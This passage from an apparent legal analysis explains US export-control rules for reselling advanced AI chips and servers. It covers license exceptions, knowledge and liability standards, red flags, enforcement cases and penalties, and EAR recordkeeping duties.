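A Chinese data center with one of these licenses may also need authority under § 744.24, the control on remote access. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so 759 H200s serving Chinese customers exceed the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the new control to data centers "wherever located", which would include those in Shanghai. It is unclear whether a license that BIS issued before November 2026 for exactly this service also satisfies § 744.24. An operator in this position should ask BIS well before the February 2027 deadline for existing services.

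### Approved companies in the United Arab Emirates

The July 2026 rule for the UAE makes advanced computing hardware license-free only for recipients that BIS has approved by name, according to National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), although press coverage described the hardware as license-free there. Every end user needs approval, so an approved company cannot receive chips on behalf of an unlisted one.

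When an approved company sells a chip, its approval does not transfer to the buyer. The table shows what would happen if G42, one of the approved Emirati companies, sold servers it had received without a license. It assumes that the UAE license requirement still covers the strongest chips after the November 2026 rule and that no other restriction applies.

| Buyer | New license needed? |
|---|---|
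| Microsoft, for its data center in Dubai | No |
| A Dubai bank that is not on the list | Yes |
| A German-owned company in Germany | No |
| A Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned company in Germany | Yes |

G42 may have less freedom to sell servers that arrived under an earlier license. Morgan Lewis notes that the US government promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it announced licenses for certain Middle Eastern countries. BIS's later approval of G42 would not obviously cancel the conditions on those licenses. Identical servers could therefore have different resale terms, so G42 would need to know which authorization each one arrived under.

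Covington notes that the restrictions in part 744 still apply to approved companies, so they also have to check who their customers are. For example, G42 would need a license to sell a server to a Chinese company's Dubai office, or to rent Chinese companies enough chips to exceed the threshold in § 744.24.

If BIS lets G42's approval expire in April 2027, suppliers will need a license to send it more chips. G42 could keep running the servers it already had, because continuing the same use is not a transfer. Moving the servers to a different company in the group could count as a transfer if that company became the new end user.

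An unlisted company can apply for a license to buy particular servers, or ask BIS to add it to the approved list by requesting an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary decides requests to join the list within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS notifies the applicant within five days of the decision. A company that expects regular deliveries rather than a single purchase has more reason to seek a place on the list than a license.

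### Which license exceptions apply to AI chips

According to Crowell & Moring, § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) allows only a short list of license exceptions for controlled AI chips. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that this limit also applies to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they operate. The November 2026 rule amended part 740 and removed several exceptions created by the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS does not explain in its summary whether the short list now applies to shipments to the five added countries, so a seller should check the amended section before relying on any exception for those shipments.

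| License exception | Does a controlled AI chip qualify? | Can it cover a resale? |
|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized (NAC/ACA) | Only weaker data center chips and powerful consumer chips | Yes |
| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Yes, for development, production or storage | Not to the final user |
| Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment (RPL) | Yes, for repairs | No |
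| Temporary Imports, Exports, Reexports, and Transfers (TMP) | Probably only for testing and repair | No |
| Additional Permissive Reexports (APR) | Almost certainly not | No |

An exception removes only the license requirements it was written for. If the buyer is on the Entity List, for example, none of these exceptions will normally remove the need for a license.

### Weaker chips and consumer chips

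NAC and ACA are the most useful exceptions for a reseller because they can cover delivery to a new end user. They apply to the weaker data center chips in 3A090.b and to consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100 does not qualify because it is a data center chip in the top tier, 3A090.a. A gaming card with a TPP of 5,300 is also in 3A090.a, but it can qualify because its maker did not design or market it for data centers.

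NAC and ACA were originally a single exception. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* describes how BIS clarified NAC in April 2024 and created ACA alongside it. NAC covers shipments to Macau and D:5 countries, and to companies that are headquartered or have a parent company there. The seller must notify BIS at least 25 days in advance, and BIS can respond that the shipment needs a license. ACA covers other eligible transactions, including in-country transfers, without that notice.

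A Japanese dealer could use ACA to send gaming cards with a TPP of 5,300 to a shop in Vietnam, which is in D:1. To send the same cards to Shanghai, the dealer would have to notify BIS under NAC and wait for the result. Both exceptions predate the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule probably did not remove them.

### Chips on their way through a factory or warehouse

License Exception ACM came from the AI Diffusion Rule but survived its rescission, according to Morrison Foerster. It allows companies to send controlled AI chips to a private business for development, production or storage before they go to the final user. The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* requires that the items ultimately go to customers outside Macau and Country Group D:5, unless otherwise authorized. Neither the business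 nor its ultimate parent can be in those places. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary of the original rule, adds that the business cannot act for an entity that a foreign government wholly owns or controls.

The ACM exception became much more important when BIS added Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore to the controlled destinations. If TSMC sends H100s to a server manufacturer in Malaysia, ACM can cover the shipment. The manufacturer can then send the finished servers to a German-owned company in Germany without a license. It needs a license to send them to a Thai company in Thailand, because ACM covered the chips only while they were on their way to the final user. It also needs a license to keep some of the servers and train its own models on them.

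A distributor in Singapore can use ACM to store new servers before it has buyers for them. It must still make sure that none will go to China without separate authorization, which is difficult to promise when the buyers are unknown. A dealer in used servers has a weaker claim to the exception. Storing a used server before resale seems to fit the wording, but BIS created ACM for the supply chain of new products, so the dealer should check before relying on it.

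### Repairs, temporary use and permissive reexports

RPL lets a company send replacement parts for equipment that reached its owner lawfully, and return equipment after servicing. If an H100 fails in a Malaysian data center, the supplier can replace it with another H100. The supplier cannot use RPL to send a faster chip, because the replacement must not improve the machine. The owner or repairer must destroy the faulty chip or return it to the supplier, so the chip cannot go to a local dealer.

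If the Malaysian data center sends a whole server to Japan for repair, the trip to Japan normally needs no license. The return trip is a reexport to a controlled destination, but RPL can cover it. RPL would not apply if the Japanese repairer instead sold the server to a different Malaysian company.

TMP covers items that leave a country for a limited time, usually up to a year. Among ordinary goods, these include tools that employees take abroad and products shown at trade fairs. Before the November 2026 rule, § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) seems to have limited TMP for controlled AI chips to inspection, testing, calibration and repair. Under that limit, a Japanese company could use TMP to send a faulty server to a repairer in Malaysia, but not to lend a working server to a Malaysian customer for six months. If the company decides to sell the server while it is in Malaysia, it needs separate authorization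 for the sale.

The APR exception lets companies in certain allied countries reexport some goods without a separate US license. But in Covington's account of its use for the UAE, the goods must be controlled for national security reasons and must not be controlled for export to Country Group A:1. BIS controls chips under 3A090 for "regional stability", a separate category in the EAR, so they do not meet the first condition. Encryption servers under 5A002.z have a national security control, but it also applies to exports to most A:1 countries, so they normally fail the second.

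## What each party must know and who is liable

A company that resells an AI chip without a required license has violated the EAR, unless a license exception covers the sale. Whether anyone else in the supply chain is liable usually depends on what they knew.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells an H100 server to a Japanese distributor, which sells it to a German-owned company in Germany. Neither sale needs a license. Two years later, the German company sells the server, without the required license, to a Shanghai group's German subsidiary. The German company is liable because it made the unlawful transfer. That sale alone does not make the manufacturer or the distributor liable. But if the distributor knew when it sold the server that the German company was buying it for the Shanghai group, the distributor would be liable too.

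### How responsibility divides along the chain

| Party | Its own duties | How another company's violation can make it liable |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Classify the chip and check its own customer | It ships chips that it knows will go on to a prohibited buyer |
| Distributor | Check the buyer and destination of each delivery | It delivers to a company that it has reason to think is a front |
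| Server builder | Classify the finished server and check its customer | It repairs a server that it knows someone diverted |
| First buyer | Follow any license conditions and check before a resale, move or change of use | It arranges an unlawful shipment that another company makes |
| Later buyer | Make the same checks before its own resale | It buys a server that it knows arrived unlawfully |

Section 764.2 of the EAR also makes it a violation to cause, aid or abet someone else's violation, or to make a false statement in connection with an export, reexport or transfer. The false statement does not have to go directly to the US government. If the Shanghai group's subsidiary gives the German seller a forged ownership chart, the subsidiary is liable for the forgery. The seller may still be liable for the sale, because some license requirements apply even to a seller who was deceived.

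### What counts as knowledge

Under § 772.1, knowledge includes certainty about a fact and awareness of a high probability that it is true or will become true. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A dealer who tells a customer not to reveal where the chips are going therefore makes its own position worse. According to Morgan Lewis, the most important trend in enforcement is BIS's growing emphasis on the "high probability" part of the definition.

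A July 2025 case against Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, shows how BIS applies the definition. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that one of its Chinese customers was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's legal team noticed the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then supplied another organization associated with it. BIS treated those later exports as violations too. Cadence admitted to 61 violations of the EAR and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. The combined penalties and forfeitures were $140 million. A chip distributor could have the same problem if its lawyers reject a buyer and its sales staff then accept an order from the buyer's sister company.

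### Which requirements apply regardless of knowledge

Some license requirements impose strict liability, which means that a seller can violate them without knowing the relevant facts.

| Requirement | Does it depend on knowledge? |
|---|---|
| License for a controlled destination, including the five added countries | No |
| License for a buyer on the Entity List | No |
| Headquarters rule for weaker chips (3A090.b) | Yes |
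| Headquarters rule for the strongest chips (3A090.a) | Not since January 2025, but the November 2026 rule may have changed this |
| License for remote access to a data center (§ 744.24) | Yes |
| License for a military end user that BIS has not listed | Yes |

The two tiers differ because in January 2025 BIS moved the headquarters requirement for the strongest chips to § 742.6, which has no knowledge condition. The original 2023 requirement applied only if the seller had knowledge that the chip was going to a covered company, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a note on the May 2026 guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells. A seller deceived about a buyer's Chinese parent would therefore have a defense if it had sold a weaker chip, but not an H100.

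The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide license requirement from § 742.6, but BIS does not say in its summary whether the headquarters rule for the strongest chips stayed there. If BIS moved the headquarters rule back to § 744.23, the knowledge condition may apply again. A seller should assume strict liability until it has checked the amended text.

A seller is strictly liable for its own transaction, but not for everything the buyer does afterwards. If a Japanese dealer ships a server to a genuine German buyer, and the buyer unexpectedly sends it on to China, only the buyer has made an unlicensed reexport.

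Strict liability applies only to civil penalties. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

### Red flags and the duty to ask questions

BIS lists warning signs, or "red flags", in Supplement No. 3 to part 732. They include a buyer who will not explain what a product is for, a product that does not suit the buyer's business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller that notices a red flag has to look into it. If the seller cannot find an innocent explanation, it should stop the sale or take the matter to BIS. If the seller goes ahead anyway, BIS may treat the unexplained red flag as evidence of knowledge.

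The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added eight red flags in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Most of those in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) concern chipmaking equipment, but two are also useful to server sellers. One is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. The other is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, especially if the seller used to supply that company with similar goods.

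BIS published guidance on the diversion of AI chips on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It told sellers to look closely at customers that only began buying advanced chips after the first controls of October 2022, and to check whether the data center named in an order could run the equipment. A seller can do the second check by comparing the power the equipment needs with the power the building has. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 system draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 400 of them need up to about 4.1 megawatts before cooling. If a buyer orders 400 for a building with a one-megawatt power supply, most of the servers are probably going somewhere else.

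The guidance makes it harder for sellers to argue later that they failed to recognize a warning sign BIS had publicly described, but it did not create new license requirements.

It is less clear how much a seller must investigate when nothing looks wrong. Under Supplement No. 3, a seller that sees no red flags can generally rely on what its customer says. But in the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes "robust due diligence" on customers part of complying with the control on remote access, for foreign foundries as well as for data centers and chip exporters. The two positions are hard to reconcile because § 744.24 applies only if the seller has knowledge. A seller that asked no questions about an ordinary-looking customer might have no knowledge and still have failed to do the checks BIS expects.

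It is safer to investigate ownership for every sale of a controlled AI chip. For the most powerful chips, this may be the only protection against strict liability.

### What invoices and contracts can do

Exporters must put a destination control statement on the commercial invoice when they ship most items on the Commerce Control List out of the United States. Section 758.6 sets the wording. The statement tells the recipient that the US government controls the goods and has authorized them only for the named destination and consignee or end users. It also tells the recipient not to resell or transfer them, even inside another product, without US approval or other authorization under US law.

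The statement is a warning and does not create a separate license requirement. A German company that received an H100 server with this statement on the invoice can still sell the server to another German-owned company without a license if the EAR otherwise allow the sale. However, the seller would have difficulty claiming that it did not know about US export rules.

Section 758.6 does not require the destination control statement on shipments between foreign countries. A server built in Taiwan and delivered to Malaysia may have no warning on its invoice, although the EAR cover it just as they would a server from Texas. A buyer should therefore not treat a missing statement as permission to resell.

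Contracts can fill some of this gap. A supplier can require its customer to:

- name the end user and the data center
- ask before reselling or moving the servers
- report any change in its ultimate parent
- allow inspections, and accept that deliveries will stop if it breaks these promises

These terms help the supplier detect a problem early and let it exit the deal lawfully. If a Malaysian customer reports that a Beijing group has bought the company, the supplier can withhold the next delivery without breaching the contract.

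A contract cannot make an unlicensed sale lawful or transfer liability under the EAR. If a distributor promises to "take full responsibility for export compliance", BIS can still penalize the supplier for the supplier's own unlawful shipment. The supplier may be able to recover money from the distributor, but that would not restore its export privileges. The promises also normally bind only the companies that signed them, so the supplier has no contractual claim against the distributor's customers unless the distributor obtains similar promises from them. A signed promise also does not outweigh obvious facts, so a certificate naming a hospital as the end user is little help if the hospital has 20 beds and has ordered 1,000 H100s.

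### General Prohibition Ten

Under General Prohibition Ten, in § 736.2(b)(10), anyone who knows that someone has violated the EAR in connection with an item subject to the EAR, or is about to, may not buy, sell, transfer, finance, store, use, lend, transport, service or dispose of that item. The prohibition applies at every later stage, so it can cover a fourth owner who knows about the original violation but had nothing to do with it.

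A buyer who acts in good faith is protected only until it learns that the chips were exported illegally. Suppose a data center in Norway buys 100 used H100s in January and discovers in June that the seller had smuggled them out of the United States. It did not violate General Prohibition Ten by using the chips from January to May, because it did not know about the smuggling. From June, it violates the prohibition if it keeps running the chips, sells them, or stores them, even if they are switched off.

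A data center holding chips that were exported unlawfully can resolve the problem by reporting the violation to BIS and asking for permission under § 764.5 to keep using, move or otherwise deal with them. It should not return them to the seller without that permission, because the return would be another transfer or reexport of unlawfully exported goods.

The prohibition also affects companies that never own a chip. If they know that servers arrived unlawfully, a bank may not finance their purchase and a repair company may not fix them. It is less clear whether someone who rents computing power "uses" the chips. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing treated the rental as a service that sent no item to the customer, which suggests that the customer isn't using them. But a customer who knows that the provider's chips were smuggled would be unwise to rely on those opinions, since paying the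 provider could count as helping it use them.

### The May 2026 relief for data centers

General Prohibition Ten created a serious problem for some data centers when BIS clarified the headquarters rule on 31 May 2026. For example, a Chinese-owned cloud company in Malaysia might have received 1,000 H100s in late 2025 from a supplier that thought BIS had stopped enforcing the license requirement. Once BIS announced that the requirement had applied all along, the company would have had reason to know that its chips had arrived unlawfully. Read literally, General Prohibition Ten would have required it to stop using them at once.

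The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore wrote in the same guidance that genuine data center operators that otherwise comply with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips "because of this guidance, until further notice from BIS". Hogan Lovells reads this as suggesting that these activities would not violate General Prohibition Ten. That reading makes sense because the activities closely resemble those listed in the prohibition.

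The guidance can also be read more strictly, because BIS wrote that it does not require operators to stop but did not mention General Prohibition Ten. An operator that already knew about the violation from another source, such as an email in which its supplier admitted ignoring the license requirement, could not be sure of the relief. An operator that lied about its ownership to obtain the chips would also have trouble describing itself as genuine.

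The relief also does not excuse the supplier that shipped the chips, and it does not allow new deliveries. BIS refers to "ongoing" use, so an operator that received unlicensed chips after 31 May 2026 probably cannot rely on the relief. The list does not include financing, so a bank that accepts the chips as security for a new loan has no clear protection.

Greenberg Traurig calls the relief limited and temporary, and suggests that BIS's reference to voluntary self-disclosure may mean the agency will look more closely at past sales. Under § 764.5, a company can report its own violation in the hope of a lower penalty. Suppliers that sold to Chinese-owned data centers between May 2025 and May 2026 have the most reason to consider disclosure, although it would give BIS evidence it could use against them.

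The relief probably still covers the use and storage of chips that arrived before the guidance, because it lasts until BIS gives further notice and BIS does not mention withdrawing it in the summary of the November 2026 rule. One argument against this is that BIS granted the relief to deal with confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has now formally rescinded. The November 2026 rule also contains the statements about earlier data centers that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, and BIS could argue that some of them amount to further notice.

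The relief almost certainly does not replace a license under § 744.24. If the cloud company in Malaysia uses all 1,000 H100s to serve Chinese customers, it exceeds the threshold and needs a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. After that date, an operator without a license would struggle to show that it was "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". It might still be able to keep the chips and serve other customers. An operator that depends on the relief should ask BIS to confirm its position in writing before the deadline.

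### Civil and criminal penalties

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 (as of the January 2025 inflation adjustment) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore $374,474 for a server worth $100,000 and $600,000 for one worth $300,000. A company can face a separate penalty for each unlawful sale.

In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed reexports. Miller & Chevalier reports that this was twice the value of the transactions and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. The company had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS added a customer to the Entity List. Its compliance staff then concluded that the machines were foreign-made by applying "substantial transformation",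 a test from customs law that the EAR do not contain. A server builder in Malaysia could make the same mistake if it assumed that assembling American parts into a Malaysian product ended US control over them.

The criminal penalty for a willful violation is a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, conspiracy or money laundering.

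BIS can also deny a person or company export privileges. A denial order generally bars its target from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR, and bars others from supplying the target with those items. After certain criminal convictions, the denial can last up to ten years. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the target. The temporary order usually lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

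Reporting a violation can help a company avoid criminal charges. Bosch, the German engineering group, paid a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 over German-made sensors and software for Huawei. The Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges, citing Bosch's voluntary disclosure, its cooperation and its prompt corrections. BIS found that the company's small US export compliance team lacked the expertise and resources to handle a new foreign direct product rule. The goods were not AI chips, but the case confirms that BIS will apply such a rule to products a foreign company makes in its own country.

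### Criminal cases over diverted AI chips

The Justice Department has brought several cases over AI chips that allegedly reached China through other countries. The accounts below rely on its announcements, and the charges are allegations unless the defendant has pleaded guilty or been convicted.

**Servers sold through Southeast Asia.** In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people linked to an American server manufacturer. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the end user. The manufacturer assembled many of these servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least about $510 million were diverted in a few weeks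 of April and May 2025. The charges include conspiracies to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. When the charges were announced, two of the defendants were under arrest and the third was a fugitive.

According to the indictment, the group also filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If so, an inspector who only counted boxes would have found nothing missing. Checking serial numbers is better, but prosecutors allege that the group moved labels from real servers to the dummies, so an inspector would have had to switch the machines on to detect them.

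**Chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand.** In November 2025, the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against two Chinese nationals and two US citizens, including export violations, smuggling and money laundering. The indictment alleges that they used a Tampa company with "Realtor" in its name, which had never handled real estate, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments allegedly delivered 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip that is also controlled. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors say the defendants lied about the destination and received more than $3.89 million from China. The defendants had not been convicted when the department announced the charges. A real estate company ordering hundreds of AI chips is close to a textbook red flag, because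 the product does not suit the buyer's business.

In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a Texas case in which a Houston-area businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, falsifying shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. The department separately accused others of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The case mainly concerned exports from the United States, but the same false papers could mislead a later buyer abroad about whether it needed a license.

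AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026) reported in November that a $2.5 billion smuggling scandal had drawn in another Nvidia executive and that Huang was preparing to appear before the US Senate. This coverage does not establish that anyone at Nvidia violated the EAR.

### A foreign reseller with no US presence

The American cases all involved people or companies that US authorities could easily reach. It is much harder to enforce the rules against a reseller in Kuala Lumpur with no American staff, customers or bank accounts. US agents cannot arrest its director in Malaysia, and extradition depends on a treaty and usually on whether the conduct is also a crime there. If BIS imposes a $600,000 penalty and the reseller ignores it, BIS may have nothing to seize.

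BIS's most useful response is to cut off the reseller's supplies. It can issue a denial order against the reseller or add it to the Entity List. In the November 2026 rule, it also threatened foreign people involved in evasion with Entity List designations and "temporary export prohibitions". These measures work through the reseller's suppliers, which usually have more to lose than the reseller does. Once BIS has listed the reseller, a Taiwanese server manufacturer that keeps supplying it without a license risks losing its own access to American technology.

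Such threats work best against companies that plan to stay in business, such as a data center operator with $500 million of Nvidia servers that needs spare parts, software and new chips for years. They work less well against a shell company formed to buy one shipment, because by the time BIS lists it, the chips may be in China and the same people may be buying through another company. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule would not solve this, because a new shell can have different owners on paper.

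The reseller's own country can also prosecute. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's government said they might contain Nvidia chips. Lying to a supplier was already an offense under Singapore's law, so prosecutors did not need to enforce American export law. This approach fails if the supplier knew the truth or if the local authorities have no interest in the case.

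BIS also needs investigators to find violations. Its enforcement budget rose by $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and it began hiring more agents and overseas officers. It has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which Miller & Chevalier says would more than double the enforcement team. The Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that the Nvidia affair has prompted debate about whether the United States is doing enough to keep advanced chips from China. More officers abroad would help BIS catch resellers who leave dummy servers behind in a warehouse, but the officers would still need the host government's cooperation to get inside.

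## What records must be kept and for how long

To prove most violations, BIS needs paperwork from the companies involved. Part 762 of the EAR sets out which records they must keep and for how long. The basic period is five years, but a later resale can extend it for a company that knows about the resale.

### Which transactions and documents count

The August 2026 text of BIS's *Part 762* covers exports from the United States and any known reexports, in-country transfers or diversions of the exported items. It also covers "any other transactions subject to the EAR", such as the delivery to Germany of a server built in Taiwan. Transactions are covered even if they do not require a license.

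The records that must be kept include contracts, letters and emails, notes, memoranda, financial records, license papers and decisions from BIS. Due diligence files have no category of their own, but an ownership chart or an email asking about a customer's parent company would fall into one of these categories. In general, a company must keep the records it "made or obtained". A seller that never asked about its customer's ownership has no ownership records to keep, although it may have other problems if the customer turns out to be Chinese-owned.

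Dealers must also keep records of negotiations, even those that fail. A dealer can throw away a simple inquiry that it turned down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have thought the proposed deal likely to lead to a violation. If a trader asks for 500 H100s for Shenzhen but wants the invoice to show Singapore, the dealer must keep the emails even if it refused at once.

Section 762.3 exempts 36 kinds of routine document from the recordkeeping rules, such as packing material certificates, cash sheets and sales summaries. Companies also do not have to keep copies of documents they filed through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system.

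Part 762 requires companies to record serial numbers for certain exported firearms, but not for chips or servers. If an invoice lists the serial numbers of eight H100s, the seller must keep the invoice, and any copy must reproduce everything on it. If the numbers appear only on a warranty certificate, the seller can discard the certificate, because § 762.3 exempts warranty certificates from the recordkeeping rules for everything except some firearms.

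The rules for AI chips do not generally require sellers to record serial numbers. This is a weakness, because without them a seller may be unable to show that the server in a customer's rack is the one it delivered. Sellers would do well to record them anyway, and a license condition can require it.

### How to store records and when to hand them over

A company must normally keep records in the form in which it made or received them. It can keep copies instead if its storage system meets the conditions in § 762.5. The system must be able to print every record legibly, preserve the first image, and log who made any changes and when. The company also needs written procedures for running and checking the system.

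If the system stores digital images, it must be able to find all the records of a transaction given only a party's name, a country or a document reference number. BIS does not require a search by serial number, so an investigator who finds a smuggled H100 in Shanghai may have to guess which customer bought it before the seller can find the file.

BIS can ask a company in the United States to produce its records and let officials copy them at no charge. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. Companies abroad that have to keep records must also produce them on request at their own expense, but § 762.7 describes no subpoena or court procedure for them. If a Malaysian company refuses, BIS would mainly have to threaten to cut off its supplies.

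Once an agency requests records, the company also needs that agency's written permission to destroy them, even after the five years are over (§ 762.6(b)). The request can be informal and come from any government agency, so a phone call from an investigator may be enough. A company should therefore check for earlier requests before it destroys old records.

### When the five years start

Under § 762.6(a), the five years run from the latest of several events. For chip sales, these are:

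- the export of the item from the United States
- any known reexport, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion of the item
- any other termination of the transaction

In-country transfers are a recent addition to the retention rule. The 2011 text, e-CFR's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, does not mention them, and the only later amendment that BIS lists for the section dates from September 2022, a few weeks before the first AI chip controls. Under the older wording, a resale within Germany would not clearly have restarted the retention period.

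The word "known" matters most for resales. It has the same broad meaning as "knowledge" elsewhere in the EAR, so an exporter with strong reasons to think its customer has sold a server should treat the sale as known, even without seeing a contract.

The third event covers deals that end without a shipment. If a customer cancels an order on 1 May 2027, the seller must keep the file until 1 May 2032. The third event can also lengthen the period for a completed sale, because a contract that includes three years of servicing may not terminate until the servicing ends. For the same reason, an operator that rents out chips should count the period from the end of the service rather than the day the tenant signed up.

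This list is harder to apply to chips made in Taiwan. If a server goes directly from Taiwan to Germany, no export from the United States starts the period. The shipment is a reexport, but the words "such item" could be read to mean only items exported from the United States. The seller can avoid the problem by counting from the delivery, the end of the contract or the last known resale, whichever is latest.

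### A worked example

A company in Texas exports an H100 server to a German-owned company in Germany on 15 March 2027. On 10 June 2029, the German company sells the server to another German-owned company in Germany. Neither sale needs a license. The table assumes that each contract ended on delivery, that no agency has asked for the records, and that part 762 applies to both German companies.

| Party | Must keep its file until, if the exporter learns of the resale | Must keep its file until, if the exporter never learns of it |
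|---|---|---|
| Texas exporter | 10 June 2034 | 15 March 2032 |
| First German company | 10 June 2034 | 10 June 2034 |
| Second German company | 10 June 2034 | 10 June 2034 |

The resale extends the exporter's retention period by more than two years, but only if the exporter knows about it. The new period runs from the date of the resale, not the date the exporter learned of it. If the exporter learns of the resale in 2031, it still has its 2027 file and must keep it until June 2034. If it learns in 2033, it may already have lawfully discarded that file, and would then have to keep only what it still had and anything new it received about the resale.

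The first German company knows about its own sale, so its record-keeping period doesn't depend on what the exporter knows. It must keep its 2027 purchase records as well as its 2029 sales records, because both concern the same server. If the second German company resells the server in 2031 and tells the first, the first company's period restarts.

An exporter that requires its customers to report every resale could therefore have to keep a file for a decade or more, while one that doesn't ask about resales can discard it after five years. Storage is cheap, so this is unlikely to change anyone's behavior much. But the most careful sellers must keep records the longest, and those that don't ask may discard their files on chips that have had many owners.

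### Whether a foreign reseller has to keep records

Part 762 applies to anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" who takes part in a covered transaction, including as an agent. It also applies to anyone, in the United States or abroad, who has to keep records under any provision of the EAR.

A Malaysian reseller with no American parent, staff or assets is hard to fit into the first group. The server it sells is subject to the EAR, but that status applies to the server, not the company. BIS could argue that a company accepts US jurisdiction by dealing in such goods, but then the first group would exclude almost nobody, and BIS would have had little need to mention people abroad separately.

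The reseller's activities can still put it in the second group. BIS's list of other record-keeping provisions includes those on licenses, the de minimis calculation, the supply chain certificate for foreign-made products, and the exceptions for repairs and manufacturing. If the Malaysian company gets a license to send a server to Thailand, it has to keep records of that transaction. A German company that sells a server to its neighbor without needing a license or an exception may have no duty to keep records of the sale.

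BIS could reply that its list also includes part 736, whose general prohibitions apply to people everywhere. But most of those prohibitions forbid transactions and do not themselves require anyone to keep records, so they are a weak basis for a worldwide recordkeeping duty.

The German company should keep its records anyway. If BIS later asks why the company sold an H100 without a license, an ownership chart from the time of the sale is the best evidence that the buyer had no Chinese parent. A supplier can also require record-keeping in the contract, which avoids the question of jurisdiction.

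### Whether records pass to the next owner

Under part 762, the company that made or obtained a record must keep it, but it does not have to give its records to the buyer when it sells the server. In the example, the second German company must keep the invoice and emails it receives, but it has no right under part 762 to see the export papers from 2027.

The buyer may need some of those papers because it cannot tell from the hardware whether the server arrived under a license with resale conditions, under an exception or without a license. Before paying, it should ask for the chip's classification, the authorization for each earlier shipment and any conditions that still apply. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance suggests asking the US exporter for help with the classification, but the exporter may be unable to help once it has thrown away its file.

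When a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company keeps its records and the duty to retain them. If the buyer acquires only the servers, the records stay with the seller. Part 762 does not name anyone to take over those records if the seller later closes, so the buyer should get copies while the seller still exists.

### Limitation periods and sanctions records

The government currently has five years from a violation to begin a penalty case under the Export Control Reform Act. Officials can also ask for information about an export for five years, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the Census Bureau's export filing rules.

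The record-keeping and limitation periods can end at different times because they start from different events. In the example, the government would have until March 2032 to bring a case over the original export. If the exporter knows about the resale, it must keep its file until June 2034, when the government could still bring a case over the resale.

US sanctions rules have a longer record-keeping period. In April 2024, Congress gave the government ten years to act on violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act, the laws behind many sanctions programs. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then extended its record-keeping period from five years to ten. OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) finalized the change, which took effect on 12 March 2025.

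| | Keep records for | Government can begin a case for |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls under the Export Control Reform Act | 5 years from the latest starting event | 5 years from the violation |
| Sanctions under the two emergency and wartime laws | 10 years | 10 years |

The 2024 law did not change the period for ordinary chip violations, which fall under a different statute. But BIS also enforces some programs under the two older laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). A single sale can fall under both export controls and sanctions. If an American company sells servers that end up in Iran, it may need to keep the sanctions records for ten years and could face a sanctions case after the export control period has ended.

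Many companies could keep all their records for ten years, but this is harder for European banks. One commenter told OFAC that EU money-laundering rules require financial institutions to delete transaction records five years after a customer relationship ends. OFAC acknowledged the tension but kept the ten-year requirement, noting that it considers conflicts of law when it assesses a violation. A bank that finances server sales should resolve this with its lawyers before adopting a ten-year policy.

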